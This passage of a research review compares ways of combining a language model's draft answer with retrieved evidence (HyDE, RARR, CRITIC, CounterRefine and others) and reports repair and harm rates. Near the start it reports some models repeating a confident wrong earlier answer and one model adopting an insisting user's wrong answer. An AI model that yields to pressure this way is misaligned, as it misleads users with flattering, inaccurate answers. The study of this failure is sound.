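If the passages do not contain the answer, the model should usually say that it cannot tell. A confident earlier answer makes it less likely to do so. Gemma 4 abstained on 383 questions when it had only the on-topic passages and no earlier answer. With the confident wrong answer in the transcript, it abstained on 190 of those questions, repeated the wrong answer on 160 and gave a different wrong answer on 31. Nemotron almost never abstained under any wording.

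A serious weakness of a draft-first design is that the draft does the most damage when retrieval has failed, which is when an answer of "I don't know" is most needed.

The insisting user affected the models less uniformly. With only the on-topic passages, abstention rose by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5. Even with the answer available, gpt-oss abstained on 34 of the 468 questions it had answered correctly without pressure, and gave the user's answer on 19. Nemotron tended to agree instead, adopting the user's answer on 166 of the 383 questions it had otherwise got right.

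Some of the abstentions may be sensible replies to the user's request rather than responses to pressure. The user asks the model to confirm a claim, and the scoring counts "I cannot confirm that" as abstention. This version also changes the speaker and the wording together. In a separate test with search tools, Pagadala and colleagues put the same hedged sentence in either the user's message or the assistant's. On average, the speaker made no difference, though Qwen3.5 adopted the claim 7 points more often when it came from the user, and Nemotron 7 points less often.

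### Listed but never opened

The researchers supplied the passages in all the tests above. An agent that runs its own searches can fail to correct an error because it never reads the evidence against it, as happened with user suggestions in Xiao and Yu's live-search experiments. Pagadala and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 and Nemotron as search agents. The agents saw five results at a time, each with a title and a short preview, and had to open a page to read more.

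An earlier wrong answer raised the share of final answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. In eight of the ten cases where Qwen3.5 repeated the error, the page with the right answer had appeared in its search results, but it opened that page in only three of them. In Nemotron's 21 cases, the page never appeared. Returning 20 results per search instead of five found more of the right pages, but accuracy rose by only half a point, with an interval from −5 to +6.

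The researchers then placed the right page at the top of the first results, using about 25 questions per agent, but the agents still opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of episodes. Compared with putting an irrelevant passage in the prompt, putting the decisive passage there raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 points for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less largely because it kept searching. In 19 of 51 episodes it used up all 20 rounds and returned nothing, even though the passage had been in its prompt from the start. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26.

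In these searches, much of the model's apparent tendency to keep an earlier answer comes from failing to read the evidence or to finish the search. Hiding the draft from the model would not fix either problem.

### When to hide the draft

Pagadala and colleagues replayed only wrong answers in their main experiment, so removing the earlier answer could do little harm there. But a correct earlier answer can help. In the search runs, a correct hint raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron. A system that hides every draft avoids the anchoring but loses this benefit, and if the new evidence is unreliable, it may also show the over-correction that Kumaran and colleagues found.

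Hedging the draft is a milder remedy that keeps the draft available. It cut Nemotron's repetition of wrong answers from 27.5% to 7.5% when the passages contained the right one. Short, clear passages also help. In a smaller study with short excerpts that settled the question, five models saw either a hedged wrong answer or no earlier answer, and none of their 180 replies repeated the error. An extension to more questions produced one repeat in 132 replies, on an ambiguously worded question. Both included Nemotron, the model most susceptible to repeating an earlier answer.

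Why Nemotron was so much more susceptible than the others to a confident answer in longer passages is less clear. In the smaller study its replies averaged eight tokens, against 676 for Qwen3.5, so it may have been answering without working through the evidence. That would fit the finding that reasoning partly protects models against numerical anchors, but Pagadala and colleagues did not vary how much the models reasoned. Gemma 4 and Nemotron are similar in size, yet when the passages contained the answer, Gemma 4 repeated a confident error 0.6% of the time and Nemotron 27.5%. A designer can't infer a model's susceptibility from its size and would need to measure it, preferably with confident drafts and passages that do not settle the question.

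## Draft first: using an answer to find evidence against it

If a visible draft can make a model stick to its mistakes, a designer needs a good reason to produce one, usually that it improves the search. A query about a prize returns pages about the prize, which may mention a dozen winners. Once a draft names one of them, the system can search for that person together with the prize and check whether the name fits. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *CounterRefine* that an ordinary first search looks for text on the right topic rather than text that distinguishes one plausible candidate from another.

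A closed-book draft also records what the model believed before it read anything, so a developer can count both repairs and harms.

### HyDE: searching with an invented passage

An early method called HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, uses a draft only to search. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, describe these steps:

1. A language model writes one or more passages that answer the question.
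2. An encoder turns the question and each invented passage into an embedding.
3. The system averages the embeddings.
4. It returns the real documents whose embeddings are closest to the average.

With N invented passages d₁ to d_N, a question q and an encoder f, the search vector is

[f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

An invented answer often resembles a real answer more closely than the question does. It may contain false details, but Gao and colleagues expected most of them to disappear when the encoder compressed the text into an embedding. On a 2019 web-search test, the method raised a standard ranking score from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100 without training on examples of relevant documents. BM25, a word-matching method, scored 50.6.

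The improvement depended on which model generated the passages. The score was 48.9 with an 11-billion-parameter model and 61.3 with a 175-billion-parameter one. A larger model's passages may be more realistic, or they may contain the correct answer more often.

*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests the second explanation on fact-checking datasets. It groups claims by whether the invented passage already contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. The table shows how much of the correct evidence appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

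| Search | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone, all claims | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3% | 61.2% |
| HyDE, passage contained correct evidence | 40.0% | 68.4% |
| HyDE, passage did not | 23.4% | 50.8% |

The last row is lower than the first, but this does not prove that HyDE made the search worse for those claims, because the first row covers all claims, and a claim the model knows nothing about may be hard for any search method. The results suggest that much of HyDE's benefit comes from questions the model can already partly answer, which need retrieval least.

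### RARR: research, then revise

HyDE discards its invented passage after the search, whereas RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision) keeps the draft and edits it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built RARR to make any language model's output agree with sources a reader can check.

1. A language model writes questions that cover the factual claims in the draft.
2. The system searches Google for each question and keeps the most relevant excerpt.
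3. The model compares the answer implied by the draft with the answer implied by the excerpt.
4. If they disagree, the model makes the smallest edit that brings the draft into line with the excerpt. Otherwise, it leaves the draft alone.
5. The system attaches up to five excerpts to the final text.

One worked example in the prompts starts with the claim that the nostrils take turns carrying most of the air, switching about every 45 minutes. The system generates a question about how often they switch, finds an article that says about every two hours, and changes only the interval in the claim. The later Chain-of-Verification method also generates questions from a draft to check it.

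Human judges assessed passages that the model PaLM had written to answer factual questions. They found that sources supported 35.4% of the sentences before revision and 43.4% afterwards, and thought that 90% of the revised passages fully preserved the original intent. An earlier editing system, which often cut a passage down to one sentence, reached 48.3% support but preserved the intent of only 16% of passages.

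Editing one claim at a time can leave the draft inconsistent. In one test, the draft answer was that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR found a source and changed five fingers to four, but left the conclusion unchanged.

### CRITIC: checking with tools

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, added explicit criticism and repeated the process. For factual questions, it works as follows:

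1. The model reasons step by step and writes a draft.
2. It checks that the draft is the right kind of answer, then searches Google for the question and for the proposed answer.
3. It writes a criticism based on the results.
4. It writes a new answer from the draft and the criticism.
5. The system repeats the check for up to three rounds and stops early if the answer settles.

One question was about the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, and the draft answer was Darryl Keen. The first search found no name. A search based on the draft showed that Keen had held the post until July 2021, which led to a further search that found his successor, Alex Woodman. The dataset still listed Keen, so the automatic scoring counted the correction as an error.

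Gou and colleagues also ran a version that revised only the wrong drafts, which a real system could not identify with certainty. The gap between that version and the ordinary one estimates how many correct drafts revision made wrong. The first three rows below are their results for ChatGPT on 500 questions per dataset, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
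|---|---|---|---|
| Draft accuracy | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| After revising every draft | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| After revising only wrong drafts | 69.6% | 80.9% | 44.3% |
| Repair rate | 37% | 30% | 17% |
| Harm rate | 15% | 8% | 12% |

The rates are approximate because the system could correct an answer in one round and make it wrong in the next. Outdated labels, as in the Hertfordshire case, also inflate the count of harmful revisions. Revision gained only 2.2 points on TriviaQA because the drafts were already fairly close to the break-even accuracy of about 79%. Most of the improvement across the three datasets depended on the search tool, since criticism without it added much less.

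### CounterRefine: a draft, a second search and a gate

CounterRefine, Huang and Deng's six-step system for questions with short factual answers, is more cautious. It revises its answer at most once, and a fixed program can reject the revision.

1. **First retrieval.** The system searches the web with the question and keeps up to five snippets.
2. **Draft.** The model writes a short answer using only those snippets. If this fails, it answers closed-book.
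3. **Second retrieval.** The system searches for the question again and for the question with the draft attached. If the question asks who, where, when, which year or how many, it also searches for the draft alone. Each search returns up to five snippets.
4. **Merging.** The system combines all the snippets and removes duplicates.
5. **Keep or revise.** A second model call returns a decision, a short answer and one supporting snippet. The prompt permits a revision only when the evidence strongly supports a different or more exact answer.
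6. **Validation.** Ordinary program code checks any proposed revision and returns the draft if the revision fails.

The code rejects a revision that is empty or the same as the draft. It also rejects one in the wrong form, such as a long clause when the answer should be a name, or text without a figure when it should be a number. Each revision must come with a snippet that shares some of its wording. For a name, at least one significant word must appear in the snippet. For a date or quantity, at least one year, month or figure must match. The code then puts accepted revisions into a standard short form.

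One question in the test was "Who was awarded the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018?" The draft answer was Collin Roesler. Because this is a "who" question, the second retrieval used all three queries: the question, the question followed by "Collin Roesler", and "Collin Roesler" alone. The new evidence included a list of recipients that gave Annick Bricaud for 2018. The model proposed her name, and the revision passed because the name was short and appeared in the evidence. Huang and Deng credit the draft-based queries with finding the list, although their example doesn't show which of the three queries returned it.

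The system was tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have one undisputed answer. The baseline stopped after the first draft.

| Model | First draft | CounterRefine | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 67.7% | +4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 73.1% | +5.8 |

In the Claude run, the system changed about 242 answers, or 5.6%. Of these changes, 180 helped, 8 did harm, and the rest made no difference to the score. The system repaired about 11.5% of the wrong drafts and harmed about 0.3% of the right ones. At these rates, revision would raise the overall score until about 97.5% of the drafts were right.

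In the harmful cases that Huang and Deng describe, the model answered with a related fact from the evidence instead of the correct one. One question asked who appointed Mirza Hameedullah Beg as Chief Justice of India in 1977. The draft correctly named the president, Fakhruddin Ali Ahmed, but a snippet mentioned the government behind the appointment, and the model switched to Indira Gandhi. A rule that checks for words shared by the answer and the evidence cannot catch this mistake, because the wrong name is in the evidence.

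Some of the corrections made the draft answer more specific rather than reversing it. For a question about the year Fazal Ilahi Chaudhry joined the Muslim League, the draft answer was "1940s" and the revised answer was 1942.

### What produced the improvement?

CounterRefine improved on the baseline, but the comparison does not show that a model should answer before seeing evidence, because both methods start with retrieved text. The draft answer is usually based on the first five snippets, so CounterRefine tests the effect of going back for more evidence after a first reading.

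CounterRefine also uses more searches, snippets and model calls than the baseline. The baseline makes one search, receives at most five snippets and uses one model call. CounterRefine makes three or four searches, collects up to 15 or 20 snippets before removing duplicates, and uses two calls. Some of the gain might come from reading more snippets rather than from including the draft in the queries. An experimenter could test this by giving the baseline the same number of snippets from queries that leave out the draft. Whether a model does better by revising a draft or by answering afresh from the same evidence is a separate question. Each SimpleQA result also comes from a single run.

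Huang and Deng compared variants of the system on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article. The table shows how often each variant's answer exactly matched the expected one.

| Variant | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Full CounterRefine | 76.0% | 71.7% |
| Second search uses only the original question | 76.0% | 71.7% |
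| No validation rules | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| No standard short form | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| Simple reconsideration | 74.7% | 72.0% |

Leaving the draft out of the queries made no difference to either score. This is only weak evidence against draft-based queries. Each question in this version of HotpotQA comes with ten paragraphs, and the first pass could keep all ten, so there was almost nothing new to find with a better query.

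The ablation shows that reconsidering an answer can help when the documents stay much the same. Even simple reconsideration gained four or five points over the first draft. Part of that gain may come from better phrasing, since an exact match requires the expected wording. For the full system, a more forgiving score based on shared words rose by only 2.2 points for Claude and 1.3 for GPT-5. The other variants differ from the full system by at most four questions out of 300, so Huang and Deng claim only that the whole system beats its baseline, not that each part contributes.

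The search agents that Pagadala and colleagues tested often did not open the right page. CounterRefine avoids this failure by putting the snippets directly into the prompt.

### When a wrong draft steers the search

The Jerlov search worked because a page relevant to the wrong candidate also named the right one, as a list of winners can. A popular error is harder to correct because a query that contains it can return pages that repeat it.

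Searching with a draft's own sentences can return sources that repeat its errors. Gao and colleagues tried this with RARR on a draft that said California produces the most peaches, and the search found an article that agreed. RARR's usual method generated the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" and found a newer article, in which South Carolina had overtaken California. They warn that using sentences as queries may encourage confirmation bias. Their combined score could even favour the biased search, because it rewards agreement with the retrieved text and penalizes edits, so an uncorrected draft can score well if the retrieved text repeats its error.

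Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish bias in selecting evidence from bias in interpreting it. A draft-based query can bias the selection even if the model then interprets the evidence fairly, much as a user's wrong suggestion did for two of the models tested by Xiao and Yu. *Bengali Hallucination Detection with Retrieval and Programs* (2026) describes a fact-checking system with a similar risk. The system combines a question and a proposed answer into one statement and searches with it, so a false answer can influence which evidence is used to judge it.

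CounterRefine and CRITIC reduce the danger by also searching for the question without the draft. But CounterRefine's repeated search for the question may mostly return snippets the system already has. For a "who" question, as many as ten of about fifteen distinct snippets could then come from queries containing the draft. If several of those ten copy the same mistake, the model may count them as independent support, as the models in Naphade's experiments did with reworded passages.

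The search may be biased even when the query leaves out the draft. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight embedding retrievers, all built on language models. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer, with the well-known answer in one and an alternative of the same type in the other. They then measured how strongly each retriever's underlying model predicted the well-known answer without being given either sentence.

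The more strongly the model expected the answer, the higher the retriever tended to rank the sentence containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The correlations were still positive, at 0.13 to 0.30, when that sentence described the wrong relationship and so did not answer the question.

The size of the effect in a real search is uncertain, because the sentences were short and artificial, and Avigad and colleagues used only cases in which the model already favoured the well-known answer. Still, a retriever and an answering model that learned from similar text may share an outdated belief. If they do, even a neutral question could lead back to the answer in the draft.

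### What a cautious gate gives up

A gate is the part of the system that decides whether a revision goes ahead. Without one, a model may edit a draft just because it was given something to read. When Gao and colleagues removed RARR's agreement check, the system changed a sentence about how a starfish reached the Great Barrier Reef from "ocean currents" to "ballast water". The retrieved page only said that ballast water, which ships carry for stability, is a common route for invasive species in general. Without the check, automatic scores for source support and for preservation of the draft both fell on PaLM's factual passages.

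The same caution can block good corrections. RARR rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the original text, so it is poorly suited to a draft that is wrong throughout. CounterRefine's rules could reject "12" if the supporting snippet spells out "twelve", or a correct total that the model had to add up from several figures. The rules also check every proposed revision but require no evidence when the model keeps the draft, so an unsupported draft survives by default. CounterRefine's very low harm rate therefore comes partly from its design and doesn't prove that the model judges evidence well.

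After revision, 32.1% of all answers in the Claude run were still not correct, so nearly nine in ten of the faulty drafts went unrepaired. The gate did not cause all of these failures. The search may not have found the answer, or the model may have overlooked it. Huang and Deng do not report how many correct revisions the gate rejected on SimpleQA.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues generated and graded a revision for every draft, so they could measure that harm. Their 25,870 drafts were closed-book answers from Llama 3.1 8B, and 47.4% of them were right. Revising all of them gave a repair rate of 18% to 26%, depending on the retrieval method, and a harm rate of 6% to 7%. The best retrieval method repaired the most drafts but harmed about as many as the others.

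They then trained a gate to predict in advance whether a revision would help. It let through 94% to 96% of the repairs but also 38% to 46% of the harms, and raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 points over revising everything. Asking the model how confident it was in the draft gained less than a tenth of a point. That confidence is an estimate of whether the draft is right, rather than of how revising would change it.

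How strict a gate should be depends partly on how good the drafts are. Suppose a looser version of CounterRefine doubled the repair rate to 23% but raised the harm rate to 5%. The table compares this hypothetical gate's rates with the measured ones, assuming both sets of rates stay the same as the drafts improve.

| Draft accuracy | Strict gate (11.5% repaired, 0.3% harmed) | Looser gate (23% repaired, 5% harmed) |
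|---|---|---|
| 63.7% | +4.0 points | +5.2 points |
| 90% | +0.9 points | −2.2 points |

At Claude's accuracy on SimpleQA, the looser gate would be better, even though it does many times more harm. It would make a stronger model's answers worse, so a developer who upgrades the model may need to tighten the gate.

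## The same evidence with and without a draft

A fair comparison of the two arrangements gives a model the same passages with and without its draft. Huang and Deng's CounterRefine does not allow that comparison, because it writes its draft from search results and then collects more results before revising. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues kept the passages fixed and compared three answers to every question: the closed-book draft, a revision written from the draft and five Wikipedia passages, and an answer written from the same passages without the draft.

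The test has 25,870 questions with short answers: 3,610 that people typed into Google (NQ-Open), 7,993 trivia questions (TriviaQA), and 14,267 questions about people, films and other entities, many of them obscure (PopQA). The researchers tried three search methods: BM25, BM25 with its top 100 results re-ranked, and dense retrieval, which compares embeddings. A much larger Llama model judged whether each answer matched an accepted one.

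| Model and search method | Draft | Revision | Fresh answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, dense | 47.38% | 53.65% | 49.12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 | 47.38% | 54.63% | 50.51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, re-ranked | 47.38% | 57.75% | 55.85% |
| OLMo 3 7B, dense | 29.17% | 40.64% | 41.57% |
| OLMo 3 7B, BM25 | 29.17% | 41.77% | 42.65% |
| OLMo 3 7B, re-ranked | 29.17% | 47.39% | 49.59% |

Llama did better when it revised a draft than when it answered afresh, and OLMo did worse, whichever search method supplied the passages. Neither approach is therefore better in general, even among small models of about the same size. The re-ranker gave the best results overall, and it improved fresh answers more than revisions for both models.

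### Repairs and harms in 10,000 questions

Scaled to 10,000 questions, Llama's results with dense retrieval look like this:

| | Revision right | Revision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft right** | 4,433 | 305 | 4,738 |
| **Draft wrong** | 932 | 4,330 | 5,262 |
| **Total** | 5,365 | 4,635 | 10,000 |

The repair rate is 932 out of 5,262, or 17.7%, and the harm rate is 305 out of 4,738, or 6.4%. With these rates, the break-even formula, r / (r + h), gives a draft accuracy of about 73%. Llama's drafts are far below that, so revising all of them produces a net gain of 627 right answers.

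The 73% comes from pooling three very different sets of questions, and the rates for each set are far apart, so it doesn't show that a model with 80% accuracy should stop revising.

| Questions | Draft accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change from revising (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.2% | 33.6% | 3.6% | 90% | +4.5 |
| NQ-Open | 47.4% | 28.6% | 8.8% | 76% | +10.9 |
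| PopQA | 30.1% | 12.9% | 9.6% | 57% | +6.1 |

Revision improved Llama's TriviaQA drafts even though they were above the pooled break-even point. Both rates were most favourable on the questions the model knew best, probably because well-known facts are also easy to find in Wikipedia.

A stronger model would change the rates again. Its errors may be harder to repair, but it may also be less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest reviser tested, did so in 1.2% to 1.6% of all its drafts, compared with 3.1% to 3.3% for Llama.

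### How right drafts get lost

In the Henry VIII case, the model dropped Anne Boleyn although the top passage confirmed that answer. More often, the passages were about something else. One question asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first NBA championship. The draft, 1947, was right, but the search returned articles about the 2015 to 2018 teams, and the model changed its answer to 2015. Another asked who wrote the screenplay for *The Terminal*. Passages about *The Terminator* led the model to change its correct draft, Sacha Gervasi, to William Wisher Jr.

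The full results fit these examples. Revision made 16.5% of correct drafts wrong when none of the five passages from dense retrieval contained an accepted answer, compared with 2.7% when at least three did. In 86% of harmful revisions, the new wrong answer appeared in the passages. In just over half of the harmful revisions on PopQA, no passage had the question's subject as its title or contained an accepted answer.

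So the harm comes mostly from the model relying too much on the passages, which is the opposite of sticking to its first answer. The prompt included an instruction to keep the draft if the evidence was irrelevant, but the model often failed to identify irrelevant evidence. Better search helps only partly. With the re-ranker, fewer correct drafts lacked a supporting passage, but revision made 21.1% of the ones that still lacked one wrong, perhaps because the passages looked more relevant.

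### Choosing between the draft and a fresh answer

A system can keep memory and evidence separate and decide which to use for each question, rather than combining them in one answer. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues trained a copy of the model to make this choice, using 134,847 other questions with known answers. This copy reads the question, the draft and the passages, predicts how likely each option is to be right, and picks the most likely one. It chooses before the system has written a revision or a fresh answer, so the system only needs to write the one chosen.

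| Model and search method | Best single option | Draft or revision | Draft or fresh answer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dense | 53.65% | 55.03% | 57.08% | 56.93% |
| Llama, BM25 | 54.63% | 56.39% | 58.33% | 58.33% |
| Llama, re-ranked | 57.75% | 59.04% | 61.14% | 61.02% |
| OLMo, dense | 41.57% | 43.54% | 47.52% | 47.51% |
| OLMo, BM25 | 42.65% | 43.94% | 48.09% | 47.89% |
| OLMo, re-ranked | 49.59% | 48.82% | 53.41% | 53.25% |

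Choosing between the draft and the fresh answer did best in every row. It beat choosing between the draft and the revision by about two points for Llama and by four or more for OLMo. The Llama result seems odd at first, because Llama's fresh answer is weaker than its revision.

Picking between the draft and the revision can improve accuracy only when one is right and the other is wrong. Llama's revision usually repeats the draft, and the two differ in correctness on only 1,237 of 10,000 questions.

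The scores put a lower limit on how much more the fresh answer differs from the draft. A chooser can be right only if at least one of its options is, so a score of 57.08% means that the draft or the fresh answer was right on at least 5,708 questions in 10,000. The draft was right on 4,738 of these, so there must be at least 970 others that only the fresh answer got right. By the same reasoning, the fresh answer was right on 4,912, so it must have missed at least 796 that the draft got right. The table gives these counts for dense retrieval.

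| Per 10,000 questions | Wrong drafts set right | Right drafts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, revision | 932 | 305 |
| Llama, fresh answer | at least 970 | at least 796 |
| OLMo, revision | 1,593 | 446 |
| OLMo, fresh answer | at least 1,835 | at least 595 |

Llama lost fewer than half as many of its right answers when it could see the draft as when it couldn't, which is why revision scores higher on its own. A chooser can prevent many of these losses by picking the draft when the passages look unhelpful, and then the fresh answer's extra corrections become worth having.

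The disadvantage of a visible draft is clearer in OLMo's results. OLMo corrected at least 242 fewer wrong drafts per 10,000 when it revised them than when it answered afresh from the same passages. Anchoring would produce this result, but so would the instruction to keep the draft when in doubt.

With dense retrieval, even a perfect choice between Llama's draft and its revision would reach only 56.70%, 0.38 points less than the imperfect choice between the draft and the fresh answer. When a different model judged the answers, the gap shrank to 0.12 points, which could be chance.

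Adding the revision as a third option produced no significant gain. With dense retrieval, the revision was the only right answer on 181 of the 25,870 questions, and the chooser could seldom identify those questions. On average, the extra option changed 80 of the chooser's answers from wrong to right and 118 from right to wrong.

The researchers retrained the gate that chooses between the draft and the revision, changing parts of its prompt to find out which ones it relies on. With dense retrieval, the gate's gain over always revising fell from 1.26 points to 0.64 without the draft, and to 0.18 with passages retrieved for a different question. The order of the passages hardly mattered, since reversing or shuffling them changed the gate's accuracy by at most 0.18 points, less than the difference between two training runs.

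A simpler chooser, trained only to predict whether the draft was right, did nearly as well with two of the search methods and 0.68 points worse with dense retrieval. Predicting how a revision will turn out therefore helps, but much of the benefit comes from recognizing a weak draft after reading the evidence.

### The draft or the instructions

The revision prompt favours the draft, so the protection it gives might come from the wording alone. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues tested this with a neutral rule, which told Llama to keep the draft if the evidence supported it best and to replace it if the evidence supported another answer better. With dense retrieval, repairs rose from 932 to 984 per 10,000 questions and harms rose from 305 to 448. Accuracy fell to 52.74%, and also fell slightly with the other two search methods.

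The cautious wording prevented nearly three harms for each repair it blocked. But even with the neutral rule, revision stayed 3.6 points ahead of the fresh answer, so the wording does not explain all of Llama's advantage. Some of the rest may come from the other prompt's instruction to treat clear evidence as authoritative.

An experiment can separate the two more cleanly by keeping the review instructions and removing the draft's content. Ning, Li and Yu did this without retrieval in *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), using one model to write the draft and a stronger one to review it. The reviewer received the real draft, no draft, or an empty draft in the same format. For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft was two generic sentences and an arbitrary answer letter. The table shows accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions.

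| Writer and reviewer | Writer alone | Reviewer, real draft | Reviewer, no draft | Reviewer, empty draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

The reviewer did about as well without a draft as with one, so the first two columns alone give the misleading impression that the review made large corrections. The reviewer scored 4.5 points higher with the real draft than with the empty one in one pair and 3 points lower in the other, and either difference could be chance.

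Programming gave a different result. On 1,054 competition problems, giving the reviewer an empty program skeleton with review instructions raised its accuracy by 26 and 43 points over the question alone. The skeleton contains no solution, so a gain that large suggests that the reviewer often produced code in an unusable form when given only the question. The reviewer did significantly worse with the weaker model's real code than with the skeleton, and in the pair that Ning and colleagues broke down by difficulty, this loss grew as the problems got harder. They suggest that the reviewer patched the weak program when it should have started again. Unlike a one-word answer, which is easy to discard, a long draft contains many small decisions that a reviser can keep without examining them.

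When the researchers reversed the roles, the stronger model's drafts generally helped the weaker reviewer. A draft's value depends on whether it is better than what the reviewer would have written alone. In *Return or Revise?* the same model writes and revises, so the draft doesn't come from a stronger model. It contributes only what the model can produce from memory before the passages distract it.

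### A human check on the scores

An automated judge's error about a draft or its revision can create a false repair or a false harm. One person therefore checked 480 pairs of draft and revision from the Llama test, without knowing which answer was which, and agreed with the judge on 93% of the drafts and 92% of the revisions.

In the 470 pairs that the checker could label, revision repaired 8.5% of all drafts and harmed 5.7%, well above the 3.1% to 3.3% harmed in the full test. The judge found 5.5% harmed in the same pairs, so it does not explain the difference. The sample gives the three question sets equal weight, which explains little of the gap, because the full-test rates with that weighting would predict about 3.5%. The remaining gap is about ten pairs and may be due to chance.

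The audit has too few pairs to confirm that revision helps. The net gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +6.1, and the estimate for TriviaQA was slightly negative. The full test is much larger, and its gains of 6 to 10 points for Llama are less doubtful. But differences of a fraction of a point between choosers depend on a judge that disagrees with a person on about one answer in thirteen.

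All of these results come from models with at most 20 billion parameters. The models were given five passages at a time, all from one collection, and their answers were a few words long.

### Other ways to combine memory and search

In the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 58% of methods that support generated text with outside sources retrieve those sources before writing, while 18% write first and retrieve afterwards. When studies compare the two approaches, the systems usually differ in more than the order of these steps.

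Abdallah, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *From Retrieval to Generation*, came close to changing only the order of the evidence. They gave small models retrieved passages, passages that a language model had written from memory, or both. On Google questions, with BM25 as the retrieval method, Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the expected answer 12.8% of the time with only retrieved passages and 21.5% with only model-written ones. With both, it scored 22.3% when the retrieved passages came first and 23.3% when the model-written ones did. The order made a difference of about one point or less with all five retrieval methods. It mattered more for Mistral 7B, which scored two to four points higher on trivia questions when the model-written passages came last.

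A passage from memory resembles a draft, but the model doesn't have to decide whether to keep it. The small effect of order here is therefore evidence about where to put material in a prompt, but only weak evidence about whether a model will give up its own answer.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing sources while writing with adding citations to a finished draft, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. Human raters found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the outputs with citations added later and 69% of those with citations from the start. Adding citations later also covered more of the relevant sources. On a fact-checking set, it found 74% of the citations it should have, compared with 27% for citing while writing, but its citations were less accurate (75% against 94%). These figures measure how well the sources match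 the text. Adding well-matched citations to a draft can still leave its mistakes in place, because the method has no step for changing the answer.

### Larger models

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared commercial models' closed-book answers with fresh answers written with a web search tool available. The paper's latest version reports tests from August 2026 on 783 questions about facts from before the models' training ended. Searching was optional, and the models could search up to twice.

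| Model | Closed-book | With search available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |

These fresh answers improve on the closed-book ones far more than Llama's did, probably because live web search finds better evidence and the models read it better. The models still lose some answers they had right. Haiku searched on 681 questions. It corrected 295 of the 438 it had got wrong closed-book (67%) and missed 33 of the 243 it had got right (14%). Always picking the right answer when either of its two was right would have given 79% accuracy on these questions, compared with 74% for the searched answer alone. Keeping a closed-book draft could therefore still help, though less than searching does.

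Kale did not ask the models to revise their closed-book answers, so the test cannot show whether models that saw the draft would have kept those 33 answers or missed some of the 295 corrections.

Relying on memory first leads to errors when the facts have changed. On 288 questions whose answers had changed since training, the models skipped the search 6% to 12% of the time and were wrong every time they did. The models answered 61% to 71% of the questions correctly with their own search tools, while a simple pipeline that always put a summary of two Google results in the prompt got 85% to 91% right. The pipeline and the models' tools used different search engines, so the decision to search does not explain the whole gap.

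### Long reports

A draft of a long report can also serve as a plan. In *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a research agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro that first writes a rough report, mainly from memory. The agent uses the draft to decide what to search for next, revises the draft with what it finds, and repeats this up to 20 times. It then writes the final report from all the findings and revisions.

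The researchers compared this agent with a version that had no evolving draft but kept the other components. A judging model, which they had checked against human ratings, compared each agent's reports with those of OpenAI's Deep Research product.

| Test | Without the draft | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| General research reports, preferred over OpenAI's | 60.9% | 69.1% |
| Business reports, preferred over OpenAI's | 59.8% | 74.5% |
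| Short answers that need search, accuracy (GAIA) | 63.0% | 69.1% |

The draft helped on every test, including those with short answers that could be marked right or wrong. But the agent did not see the same evidence with and without the draft. Seeing the draft made its queries more varied and raised the share of new material in them by over 12 percentage points, so the improvement may come from better searching rather than better use of what it found. For the long reports, the judge assessed helpfulness and comprehensiveness. Han and colleagues did not count how many false statements in the first draft remained in the final version, so their results don't show whether 20 rounds of revision correct early errors or build on them.

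## Checking an answer without new evidence

In self-verification, the model checks its draft using only the question and what it learned in training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asks why, if a model can correct its answer, it did not give the correct one at first.

### What a second look can add

One reason checking an answer can help without new evidence is that a single attempt uses only part of what a model can do. A model does more computation with each token it writes, so one that answered in a few words may do better when it works through the problem.

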